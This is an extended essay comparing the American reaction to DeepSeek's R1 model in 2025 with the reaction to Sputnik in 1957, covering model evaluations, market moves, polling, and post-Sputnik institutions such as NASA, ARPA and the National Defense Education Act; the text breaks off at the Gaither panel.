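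Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented these results as a victory, saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI plan had ordered the evaluation. R1 was eight months old by then and could be expected to trail newer models, so the comparison with V3.1 is more informative. In the same announcement, NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, so developers around the world were adopting them despite the gap. That November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones.

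The evaluation of V4 Pro in 2026 was more careful. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, ran the model on chips it rented itself, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. It then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

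CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. DeepSeek's own tests had placed it level with American models only two months old. The two estimates differ because they relied on different tests. V4 came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics problems, where all the best models now score above 90 percent. It did much worse on tasks that developers could not have seen beforehand, scoring 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private programming test and 46 percent to 79 on a set of abstract puzzles that are mostly kept secret.

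The eight-month figure depends on CAISI giving equal weight to five fields, including computer security, where V4 was especially weak. It also compares only released models. But it is close to the estimates that Epoch AI and Amodei had reached by other methods fifteen months earlier. Judging by these rough measures, DeepSeek had kept pace with the American companies over that time without gaining on them.

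## Who was alarmed, and how did the alarm spread?

After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, the loudest alarm came from politicians, military officers and journalists, while most Americans told pollsters that their country was level with the Soviet Union or would catch up. In January 2025, DeepSeek alarmed investors first, then politicians the same day. Two and a half weeks later, more than half of American voters had still not heard of it.

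### Did Americans panic in 1957?

A year after Sputnik, a seminar in Washington reviewed how Americans had reacted. Its record, *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), summarizes a talk by Donald Michael, a physicist and social psychologist who had worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Michael began with two newspapers from the morning after the launch. The New York Times ran an unusual three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel put a short article on page three. He thought the Sentinel's coverage was closer to how most Americans reacted.

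Several polls supported Michael. Gallup asked people in Washington and Chicago about the satellite, and only half saw it as a blow to American prestige. Sixty percent expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. In a poll by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 percent said the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent said it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed that the United States could launch a satellite of its own within 30 days.

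These answers are evidence against mass panic, but they don't show indifference. Opinion Research found that 49 percent thought their country was behind, slightly more than thought it was level or ahead. Gallup's sample came from only two cities. Some of the calm also came from ignorance. The first American satellite came 119 days after Sputnik, not 30. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite, and in a Baltimore survey only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what one was. That share hardly changed afterwards, despite the many articles explaining satellites. People who did not know that the same rocket could carry a satellite or a warhead had less reason to be afraid.

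Michael concluded that if Sputnik caused any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials had judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage and what commentators wrote, and both exaggerated the public's alarm. Eisenhower made the same mistake, or at least repeated it. On 7 November he told the National Security Council that, according to information he had received that day, "fear had pervaded the population". The remark appears in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*.

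Historians still disagree about how frightened people were. In *The Sputnik Challenge*, Robert Divine approved of Eisenhower's refusal to take drastic action but faulted him for failing to reassure Americans, which implies that they badly needed reassurance. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the vast majority did not panic and that "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, created the crisis. The chapter quotes both men and describes a panic that politicians and the press fuelled.

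Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, takes a position between them, agreeing that the media largely created the crisis but arguing that many members of the public shared the fear. Much of his evidence comes from readers' letters. One man warned Aviation Week that Soviet satellites might emit "transmutation beams" and turn American atomic bombs into useless lumps of iron, and other readers wrote in to correct his physics. A Los Angeles Times reader predicted another Pearl Harbor, "only a million times worse".

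The letters are good evidence of what frightened people feared, but not of how many people were frightened, because calm people seldom write to newspapers. The polls are better evidence of that, and they support Mieczkowski, but they mostly measured reactions to Sputnik 1, before the second satellite and the American failure in December. Eisenhower's approval in Gallup's polls did fall, from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, though a weak economy and the conflict over school integration in Little Rock, Arkansas, also hurt him.

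### The press conference of 9 October

The furore over Sputnik took several days to build, according to NASA. An introductory note to *John Foster Dulles to James C. Hagerty, October 8, 1957* says the White House had expected a Soviet satellite but not the public concern. In that memorandum Dulles, the secretary of state, suggested telling the press that the satellite's importance "should not be exaggerated". Meanwhile, Senator Stuart Symington was demanding a special session of Congress. Eisenhower refused, and he also declined to speak on television because he did not want to seem alarmist, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*. Instead, he took questions from the press, and 245 reporters came.

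The transcript *The President's News Conference* (1957) opens with a United Press reporter telling Eisenhower that the Soviets had launched a satellite and claimed a successful ICBM test, and that the United States had done neither. The reporter then said, "I ask you, sir, what are we going to do about it?" Eisenhower replied with a long history of the American satellite's budget and insisted that nobody had ever considered the satellite program a race.

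Much of what Eisenhower said about the military danger was sensible. He acknowledged that Sputnik proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, but pointed out that nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how accurate their missile was, and that an inaccurate missile was not much of a weapon. He said the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He was less candid about spying from space. When May Craig of the Portland Press Herald asked about it, he said that useful pictures from satellites were a long way off, though he had asked Quarles about a reconnaissance satellite the day before.

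Eisenhower reassured reporters only late in a long session, after several admissions that suggested he was worried. He said he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles and conceded that the Soviets had possibly gained a psychological advantage around the world. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* suggests that he would have been more convincing if he had said from the start that he was unconcerned and stuck to it. The New York Post agreed with him that the satellite could not hurt anyone but wrote that Americans now knew how it felt to be "a have-not nation". A better performance might not have changed much, because the reporters wanted to know what he would do and he thought little needed doing.

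### What the government kept secret

Some of Eisenhower's best evidence came from the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles advised him to tell the public that American aircraft could photograph the country, but Eisenhower refused because it would endanger the flights. That November he wrote to his friend Swede Hazlett that some of the things he could not mention would "do much to allay the fears of our own people".

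He probably overrated what disclosure would have achieved. The intelligence agencies had seen the photographs and still issued their estimate of 500 possible Soviet ICBMs that December. If Eisenhower had published everything the government knew, he would have had to publish that estimate too.

Secrecy also caused alarm. On 21 October, Aviation Week revealed that American radars in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Its editor, Robert Hotz, complained that the stations were a secret only from the American people. Readers who had thought the Soviet Union technically backward learned that their government had known otherwise and had not told them. Some newspapers went further and accused the administration of cutting its own missile work while Soviet missiles improved.

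Clifford Furnas, who had voted for the Army's satellite in 1955 and later directed the Pentagon's research, told a House subcommittee that more openness would have given Americans more confidence in their own missiles. Wilkinson notes that on 28 December James Killian, the president's new science adviser, reported to Eisenhower that American progress was "impressive" and that the country was probably behind mainly because it had started later.

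In the spring of 1957 Eisenhower had appointed a panel, the Gaither Committee, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The panel widened its study and warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Its secret report leaked, and in December the Washington Post published a summary. The accompanying story by Chalmers Roberts described a United States "in the gravest danger in its history". Eisenhower doubted the panel's warning, but he could not explain why in detail without discussing intelligence, so the public did not hear his reasons.

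### The critics, Vanguard and the Johnson hearings

Symington, the first prominent critic in Congress, called the satellite further proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts. Senator Richard Russell, who had seen some of the CIA's secret estimates, declared that the Soviets "beyond a doubt" had a missile able to deliver hydrogen bombs across oceans, though a single satellite could not prove that. Both men were Democrats, but some Republicans also sounded alarmed. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire said it was time to worry less about the height of a car's tailfin. Jacob Javits of New York called for "a crash program" in defence, according to History News Network's *Ike's Wise Restrained Response to Sputnik*.

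The armed services had their own interest in the argument. The Army said it could have launched a satellite earlier, and Quarles admitted to Eisenhower that it could have done so by a year or more. On the night of the launch, Wernher von Braun, the Army's chief rocket designer, had begged the incoming secretary of defense for permission to launch a satellite and promised to do it in sixty days. The Air Force announced a Directorate of Astronautics to run its space research, but the Pentagon made it withdraw the plan within a week.

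The administration had raised expectations for Vanguard by promising a satellite in December. The engineers had scheduled the launch as a test of a new rocket, and such tests often fail. On 6 December the rocket exploded on its pad in front of the world's press. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik", and the New York Times reported that critics saw a blow to American prestige. The Soviet R-7 had also failed repeatedly that summer, but there were no reporters at Tyuratam, so Americans compared their own public failure with what looked like an unbroken run of Soviet successes.

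By then Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was holding hearings. One of his aides recalled that he began planning them on the night of 4 October, while entertaining friends at his Texas ranch. According to NASA's account, Johnson saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his career and his party. Symington wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate, but Johnson used the Preparedness Subcommittee, which he chaired. Both men were leading candidates for the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. By running a bipartisan inquiry, Johnson could look statesmanlike while Symington blamed Eisenhower, and Republicans blamed the previous president, Truman.

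The hearings opened on 25 November, the day Eisenhower suffered a mild stroke. They lasted six weeks and produced more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 expert witnesses, according to NASA's *60 years ago*. Outside the hearing room, Johnson said the Soviets would soon be dropping bombs from space "like kids dropping rocks onto cars from freeway overpasses". But a bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit beside it until something slows the bomb down.

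NASA's article says that the hearings persuaded Johnson to see space more as a place for science and commerce than as a battlefield. If so, the change was not yet evident on 7 January 1958, when the hearings were nearly over and he told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Within weeks, Congress turned to designing a civilian space agency.

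### A week's delay, then a market fall

Investors could have reacted to R1 on Tuesday 21 January 2025, the first trading day after its release. According to Taboga, the main reaction came between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Anyone can understand an app chart, including fund managers, few of whom read papers on reinforcement learning. The chart showed that huge numbers of people were trying the model, but gave little indication of how good or cheap it was.

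Taboga compares closing prices on the Friday and the Monday, so the changes in this table took place in one day's trading.

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

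Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock-market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The S&P 500 fell only 1.5 percent, and Nvidia, one of the biggest companies in the index, accounted for a good part of that.

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect for years ahead, and they had valued chipmakers on the assumption that AI companies would keep buying many more chips. The number of chips needed is roughly:

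chips = amount of AI work × chips per unit of work

If a new method did the same work with a tenth of the chips, people would have to use ten times as much AI to keep demand for chips level. R1 seemed to show that the number of chips needed for a given amount of work had fallen sharply, and investors evidently doubted that AI use would grow enough to make up for it.

This explains the losses better than a fear that China had overtaken America. If investors had feared that, shares in the American companies building rival models should have fallen most. Meta was spending heavily on chips for its own models, yet its shares rose, perhaps because investors expected its costs to fall. Alphabet fits this explanation less well, because it was also a large buyer of computing equipment but its shares fell 4.2 percent.

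Taboga warns against treating these figures as the effect of R1. They depend on the start and end points chosen for the reaction, and companies were also reporting earnings at the time. Economists often subtract an estimate of how a share would have moved without the event, but Taboga does not. Other news may have deepened or softened the fall, so R1's effect could be smaller or larger than 17 percent.

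Nvidia's revenue kept growing, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025, the first after the fall, to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, weekly use rose about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. OpenRouter's own growing popularity must explain some of that increase, but AI use clearly rose enough to keep demand for chips high.

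### What Americans thought about DeepSeek

Most Americans paid little attention to DeepSeek. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had the polling company Morning Consult survey 2,076 registered voters from 13 to 15 February 2025. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 57 percent had never heard of DeepSeek, 26 percent had heard of it but knew little, and only 7 percent called themselves familiar with it. By comparison, 19 percent had never heard of ChatGPT. In a later Caltech survey of registered voters, 42 percent knew of DeepSeek, about the same share as in February.

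People who knew nothing about the company could still worry about Chinese AI when a pollster asked about it. In a survey of 1,478 adults taken two to four days after the market fall, 60 percent were concerned that China might surpass the United States in AI, but only 28 percent were "very concerned" (Issues & Insights, *A 'Sputnik Moment'?*, 2025). Republicans were somewhat more concerned than Democrats, at 68 percent to 58. Fifty-four percent wanted the government to invest more in AI to stay competitive.

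ARI's poll produced more alarming answers, partly because of how the questions were asked. ARI told people that China's latest models were "on par" with American ones and offered three responses: that this threatened national security, that it could hurt the economy, or that they were not concerned. Forty-seven percent chose security, 30 percent the economy and 23 percent no concern; mild concern was not an option. Later in the poll, 46 percent said they were "very" worried about a Chinese threat to national security, just after answering a question about foreign adversaries using AI for cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure.

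The same voters were fairly confident in America's ability to compete in technology. ARI found that 47 percent were optimistic and 34 percent concerned. Gallup had found similar confidence in 1957, though the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

Some Americans were also open to using the rival's product, which nobody could do with Sputnik. In an August 2025 survey by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, 71 percent of American respondents were willing to adopt Chinese language models (Jiang, 2025, *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*). More than half of the American and European respondents would use them only on computers outside Chinese control. The respondents already used AI, so their answers are weak evidence about the general public.

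### Four views of the same chip

Officials and internet users also disagreed about what R1 meant. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American government documents, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and users of Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, discussed the Nvidia chips DeepSeek had used.

American officials saw DeepSeek's chips as a sign of gaps in the export controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the rules and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua instead concluded that the American blockade had failed and had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek's success also pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

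Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to create one. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof that the race is real. Michael described a similar loop in 1958, when Washington judged public opinion by newspapers that were reporting Washington's own alarm. Liu and Widder also conclude that technology enthusiasts in both countries know that the race story is misleading. On chips, the Zhihu engineers' posts support this conclusion better than the Reddit users' posts, because the Reddit users may have been worrying about their savings. Neither group represents its country's public.

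American politicians and investors drew nearly opposite conclusions from R1. Investors worried about falling demand for chips, while American officials, by Liu and Widder's account, argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres and power supplies quickly. Both groups could therefore call R1 a "Sputnik moment" and want very different responses.

### Who gained from the alarm

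In 1957 almost everyone who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Johnson and Symington had an issue on which Eisenhower, a popular Republican general, was suddenly weak. The Army and the Air Force could ask for more money and for control of space. Aircraft companies could expect orders, and early in 1958 North American Aviation advertised in Aviation Week that outer space would soon hold the power to keep the world free "or enslave it". Scientists gained influence when Eisenhower appointed Killian and moved his science advisers into the White House. Many of these people were sincere, and some had been asking for the same things before Sputnik.

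The American reaction also helped the Soviet Union. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency, which tracked foreign opinion, concluded that "near-hysteria" in America was making friendly countries more anxious, according to NASA. Two years later, the agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that press coverage of space had become more sober, but that people abroad still saw the Soviet Union as much more powerful than they had before Sputnik, which made Soviet propaganda more believable.

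The alarm of January 2025 hurt Nvidia, the American company at the centre of the industry, before it helped anyone in Washington. Nvidia's shareholders lost money within a day, whereas no missile maker had lost business because of Sputnik. DeepSeek gained worldwide publicity, and Xinhua could celebrate a Chinese model that had arrived "out of nowhere". In the United States, Schumer used R1 as a new argument for AI legislation, and Amodei used it to defend export controls. ARI's poll told voters that China relied on American-designed chips before asking about chip sales, and 73 percent favoured restricting those sales.

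## What did the United States build after Sputnik, and did it pay off?

Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had a full-time presidential science adviser, a new research agency in the Pentagon, a civilian space agency and a large federal programme for science education. Most of these ideas predated Sputnik, and their backers used the alarm it caused to win votes they had lacked. Government research has probably repaid its cost well since the Second World War, but economists have found little sign that the space race itself made American industry more productive.

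### Scientists in the White House

Eisenhower had scientific advisers before Sputnik. According to Physics Today's *Eisenhower scientists and Sputnik*, the physicist I. I. Rabi was chairing a Science Advisory Committee when the satellite was launched. The committee was part of an office that planned for wartime mobilization, and it had no regular role in the president's decisions. At a meeting Eisenhower held on 15 October 1957 about Sputnik and American science education, Rabi urged him to appoint a personal adviser. Three weeks later, in a broadcast address on science and national security, Eisenhower announced that he had chosen James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

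The change cost very little and gave Eisenhower people who could judge the armed services' technical claims without wanting to build the weapons themselves. But they had interests of their own. Federal support for science had fallen after a post-war expansion, and *Response to Sputnik*, American Spacecraft's history of how NASA began, says that Killian and the committee saw the space programme as a chance to renew it. The value of their advice is hard to measure because part of it lay in projects that Eisenhower turned down.

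### ARPA and the services' space plans

The Army, Navy and Air Force had studied military satellites for years, and each wanted a leading part in space. People in Washington talked of a "missile mess" at the Pentagon. In February 1958 the government put the services' space projects under a single new office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). American Spacecraft describes it as a "temporary holding operation", meant to last until the president and Congress decided who should run the space programme.

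The military plans predated Sputnik, but ARPA was a direct result of it. Within about two years the agency had lost its original purpose, having handed its civilian space projects to NASA and most of its military ones back to the services. It survived by taking on research that no single service wanted to own, such as missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests.

### A civilian space agency

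Eisenhower's first steps after Sputnik were modest. On 8 October, according to NASA, he asked the outgoing secretary of defense to bring in the Army's missile agency, whose rocket later launched Explorer 1. He did not propose a space agency until the following April, after months of pressure from Congress.

The Pentagon was the obvious choice to run a space programme because it had almost all the rockets and experience. But Eisenhower worried about the power of the military and its suppliers, and did not want to give the Pentagon another large, costly enterprise. Most of those involved also thought the United States could best prove its leadership by working openly, and that other countries would see a secret military programme as a threat. The Atomic Energy Commission, which hoped to build nuclear-powered rockets, also offered to run the programme.

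The government chose the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a cautious research body founded in 1915 and best known for its wind tunnels. Many scientists doubted that it could manage a space programme that some of them expected to cost $1 billion a year, when its own budget had only approached $100 million in the 1950s. In January 1958 NACA proposed dividing space work among four government and scientific bodies, a plan that American Spacecraft says "courted everyone and satisfied no one". NACA's main advantage was that it was available, because the Air Force and the aircraft industry had lost confidence in it and its future was in doubt.

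On 5 March Killian, Nelson Rockefeller and the budget director recommended building the new agency around NACA, and Eisenhower agreed the same day. His staff drafted the bill in less than a month. They insisted on a single head, although NACA's leaders wanted to keep their 17-member governing committee. Congress accepted the main idea but rewrote much of the bill, which had no provisions on patents or international cooperation and did not clearly separate civilian from military work. Eisenhower signed it in July, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958.

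The United States would have had a space programme without Sputnik, since Vanguard and early work on reconnaissance satellites were already under way. It is much less likely that the country would have had a separate civilian agency so soon.

The Moon program, rather than Sputnik, was the immediate cause of NASA's largest budgets. In 1961 the agency received $744 million, about 0.9 percent of federal spending, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). That May, weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By 1966 NASA's budget was $5.9 billion, eight times as large and 4.4 percent of federal spending. Its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. In his last months in office, Eisenhower had declined to commit the country to a Moon landing, so the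 1961 budget is a better measure than the 1966 budget of what he thought Sputnik required.

Federal spending on military and civilian research and development rose from a little over 1 percent of GDP in 1957 to nearly 2 percent in the mid-1960s. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* connects the increase to Sputnik and notes that scientists and historians have called the decade a "golden age" of American science. The increase did not last. Congress cut back NASA and military research after the Moon landing and the completion of the main nuclear forces, and NASA's share of the budget was below 2 percent by 1970.

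### The education bill that became a defence bill

The National Defense Education Act is the clearest case of an old proposal that succeeded because of Sputnik. According to a Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures, the Senate had passed federal education aid bills in each of the previous three Congresses, but all had died in the House. Some members feared federal interference in religious schooling. According to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, the other great obstacle was race, especially in the South, because federal money might bring pressure to desegregate.

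On the day Sputnik went into orbit, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, suggested in a memo to its chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, that an education bill might pass if they presented it as a defence measure. Hill and Carl Elliott, an Alabama congressman who had introduced several failed education bills, then renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

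*Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* points out that Eisenhower's administration had also been working on scientific training before the launch. Ponte (2016) goes further back and presents the act as the end of nearly a century in which Americans had linked education to defence. But this long history does not explain why the bill passed in 1958 and not in 1956. Supporters had the same arguments in both years, but by 1958 opponents had to vote against national defence.

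Members of Congress introduced hundreds of education bills after Sputnik. Eisenhower answered with a limited bill that offered seed money for science teaching, graduate fellowships, foreign languages and school counselling, but no general aid to schools (Education Week, 1982). The final act was similarly narrow and cost $877 million over four years.

The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* refers to a "present educational emergency" but forbids federal officials to control what any school teaches. Its largest new program was a student loan fund, for which Congress authorized $295 million over four years, a third of the act's total. A student in need could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. Interest was 3 percent and began only when repayment did, a year after the student left college. Borrowers who became public school teachers could have a tenth of their debt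 canceled for each year they taught, up to half.

Colleges were to give special consideration to good students who wanted to teach or who showed promise in science, mathematics, engineering or modern languages. Students of other subjects could also borrow, so the loans were closer to the general student aid that Hill and Elliott wanted than the act's title suggests. Congress also authorized 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three years.

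Because the National Defense Education Act was presented as a defence measure, student borrowers had to swear loyalty to the United States and sign a statement that they did not belong to subversive organizations. Maher (2017) reports in *Divided by Loyalty* that thirty-two colleges and universities refused to take part or withdrew between 1958 and 1962. Maher also describes the act as the first federal investment in low-interest student loans and the precedent for their expansion in the Higher Education Act of 1965.

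### Did NASA's contracts make industry more productive?

Places with NASA contracts grew quickly, but it is hard to show that the contracts caused the growth. NASA was in a hurry, so it looked for firms that were already good at the work, and many of those firms would have grown anyway.

Kantor and Whalley got around this problem by using declassified CIA estimates of Soviet space technology after 1958 to list the technologies that a space programme needed. Because the list came from Soviet activity, it did not depend on NASA's choice of firms. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find out which industries in which counties were already working on those technologies. An electronics industry in one county might have many such patents, while the same industry in another county had few. They compared how local industries with many of these patents and those with few developed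 between 1947 and 1992. The two groups had followed similar paths before the space race, which makes it more likely that later differences came from NASA's spending.

In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study, Kantor said that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries rose by 35 to 50 percent relative to other industries and counties. This result is well identified. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The favoured industries grew without becoming noticeably more productive, and the gains were not much larger by the early 1990s than they had been in the 1960s.

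In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimate that each dollar of NASA spending raised output by only about 30 cents. The estimate is imprecise, since their 2023 draft had put it at $1.60. They also changed their verdict from "meaningful economic effects" in the draft to "only modest" ones in the published version. In both versions, however, NASA's contracts did no more for output than ordinary government spending does, and the researchers did not find new technology spreading to nearby firms.

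Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme was mainly an engineering project, which combined existing ideas and sped up their development but added little to basic knowledge. The 2023 draft cites an older survey of space scientists, which similarly found that NASA's contribution to most technologies was incremental.

The study covers manufacturing in large urban counties. It leaves out NASA's own laboratories, its grants to universities, and benefits to other parts of the economy such as weather forecasting and communications. It would also miss the benefits of a new material or computer program that firms everywhere adopted, because the method compares places with each other and gains they share cancel out.

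### Returns to government research as a whole

*The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) looked for those shared gains by studying the whole country over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens collected every budget Congress gave five research agencies, including NASA and the Defense Department, from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 significant changes, defined as increases of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent after inflation.

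Governments sometimes change research budgets in response to the economy, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens read budget messages, committee reports and newspapers to find the motive for each change, and discarded 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation or energy shocks. They kept the funding that followed Sputnik because its motive was geopolitical. They then measured business productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over the next 15 years.

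After an increase in civilian research funding, nothing much happened for several years. Productivity then rose slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's total stock of research by 1 percent left productivity about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. Part of this gain came from the schools, roads and other public works that states and cities built over the same period. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1 percent more civilian research raises productivity by about 0.06 percent. The stock of civilian research has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so the yearly return on an extra dollar of it is roughly:

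0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

That is about $1.50 of extra output each year, a 150 percent return. Their own estimates range from 140 to 210 percent. They credit government research with about a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War. They found little evidence that military research produced any lasting gain within 15 years, perhaps because much of that research is secret or goes into developing particular weapons.

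These results seem to conflict with Kantor and Whalley's, especially as NASA accounted for most of the extra civilian money. But Fieldhouse and Mertens measure something different, gains anywhere in the economy, and cannot say which agency's research produced them. Increases in civilian funding also brought more basic research and more work at universities and government laboratories, neither of which Kantor and Whalley covered. Universities employed only 1.7 percent of NASA's total workforce in 1965, so the most productive research may have been a small part of what NASA paid for, or other agencies may have done it.

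The national estimate may also depend too heavily on one period. American productivity grew fast until the late 1960s and then slowed, at about the time that the space budget fell. Business research and public building had also grown quickly in the years before the slowdown. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust for these and other influences, but they have only one space race to study. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, raises the opposite worry, that results from studies of single programmes may not hold for government research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens give a strong reason to fund civilian research, but not to do it through a race to the Moon. Kantor and Whalley's study bears more directly on whether the response to Sputnik paid off.

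### Did the education act produce more scientists?

The evidence on the education act is much weaker. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) reviewed four of its ten main parts, including the loans and fellowships, for a White House office in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*. They concluded that these parts had "contributed to general upward trends" and had helped students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college. Cheap loans for students in need plausibly had the second effect. But student numbers were rising anyway as incomes grew and a much larger generation reached college age, so a general upward trend cannot show how many students attended because of the act.

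*Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) reports that the number of authors who published in only one year jumped from 197 in 1960 to 391 in 1961, then fell back to 195. The study attributes the jump to doctoral students and suggests that it may reflect the education act. That link is doubtful because Congress had authorized the same number of new fellowships for 1961 and 1962, which should have produced a lasting rise rather than a one-year spike. New authors had also increased sharply in 1955, when the two governments announced their satellite plans, three years before the act.

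In *A Case for American STEM Education*, Dove calls the story of students rushing into science after Sputnik "mostly fiction", because enrolments in science and engineering stayed virtually flat through the 1960s. The enrolment claim seems too strong if it refers to the number of students, since total college enrolment about doubled in the decade, but it may well be true of science's share of students. Doctoral education certainly boomed, and by the start of the 1970s American universities were producing about 1,600 new physicists a year. By then there were too few jobs for physicists, according to Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, and the number of new physicists fell to about 1,000 a year by the end of the decade.

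School science also changed. According to Astronomy, lessons before the mid-1950s dealt with everyday applications, which the historian John Rudolph calls "refrigerator physics", while scientists wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data. Sputnik brought more money and attention to reform projects that were already under way. Physicists in Massachusetts, for example, had started writing a new high-school course in 1956, the year before the launch.

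### ARPA and the Internet

People often name the Internet as the greatest benefit of Sputnik. Sputnik led to the creation of ARPA, which opened an office for computing research in 1962. In October 1969, that office's network, the ARPANET, connected its first two computers, one in Los Angeles and one in northern California. Engineers later built the Internet from the ARPANET.

But the government founded ARPA in 1958 for space projects, not to connect computers, and ARPA had given those projects away by the time it took up computing. The central technique of computer networking, dividing messages into small packets that travel separately, did not depend on ARPA either. Paul Baran at RAND, an American research institute, and Donald Davies at a British government laboratory developed it independently. Some kind of computer network would almost certainly have followed without ARPA. ARPA does deserve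 credit for funding a large working network early and for letting universities shape it. Any estimate of how many years this saved is a guess, and Sputnik deserves less of the credit than ARPA.

### A mistaken alarm can still pay for something useful

Americans alarmed by Sputnik misjudged what their country lacked. The United States came second largely because Eisenhower had put a low value on speed, and more physics graduates would not have changed that. Sputnik was therefore not evidence that American schools were failing. In space science, according to American Spacecraft, the United States had a "definite edge" after ten years of research with small rockets.

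That does not settle whether the spending was worthwhile. Poor students needed loans whether or not the Soviet Union had a satellite. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are even roughly right, the government spent too little on civilian research both before and after Sputnik, so almost any reason for spending more would have been good enough. But the alarm did affect what the country bought. Competition with the Soviet Union favoured visible feats over basic research. It also made funding rise suddenly and then fall, which is partly why so many young physicists could not find work in the 1970s.

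Whalley told the American Economic Association that people should judge a mission like the Moon programme by how much they value completing it, not by its benefits to the rest of the economy. He and Kantor do not call the programme a waste. Eisenhower valued a Moon landing too little to pay for it. Kennedy wanted one mainly to beat the Soviet Union, and by that measure the programme succeeded in July 1969.

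## Did the fear of a missile gap cause a needless arms build-up?

Fear of a missile gap probably made the American missile force larger, though nobody can say by how much. In September 1961 the Kennedy administration planned for 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of ICBMs, and Kennedy's defence secretary had already concluded that the gap favoured the United States. But most of the new missiles could survive a surprise attack, which made some of them worth having even without a gap.

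### The Gaither panel's programme

The Gaither Committee presented its secret report to the NSC on 7 November 1957, four days after Sputnik 2. The committee, officially the Security Resources Panel (1957), thought protecting American bombers was more urgent than building shelters. It wanted the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to have perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off before a surprise attack arrived. Once the Soviets had ICBMs, crews would have to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base.

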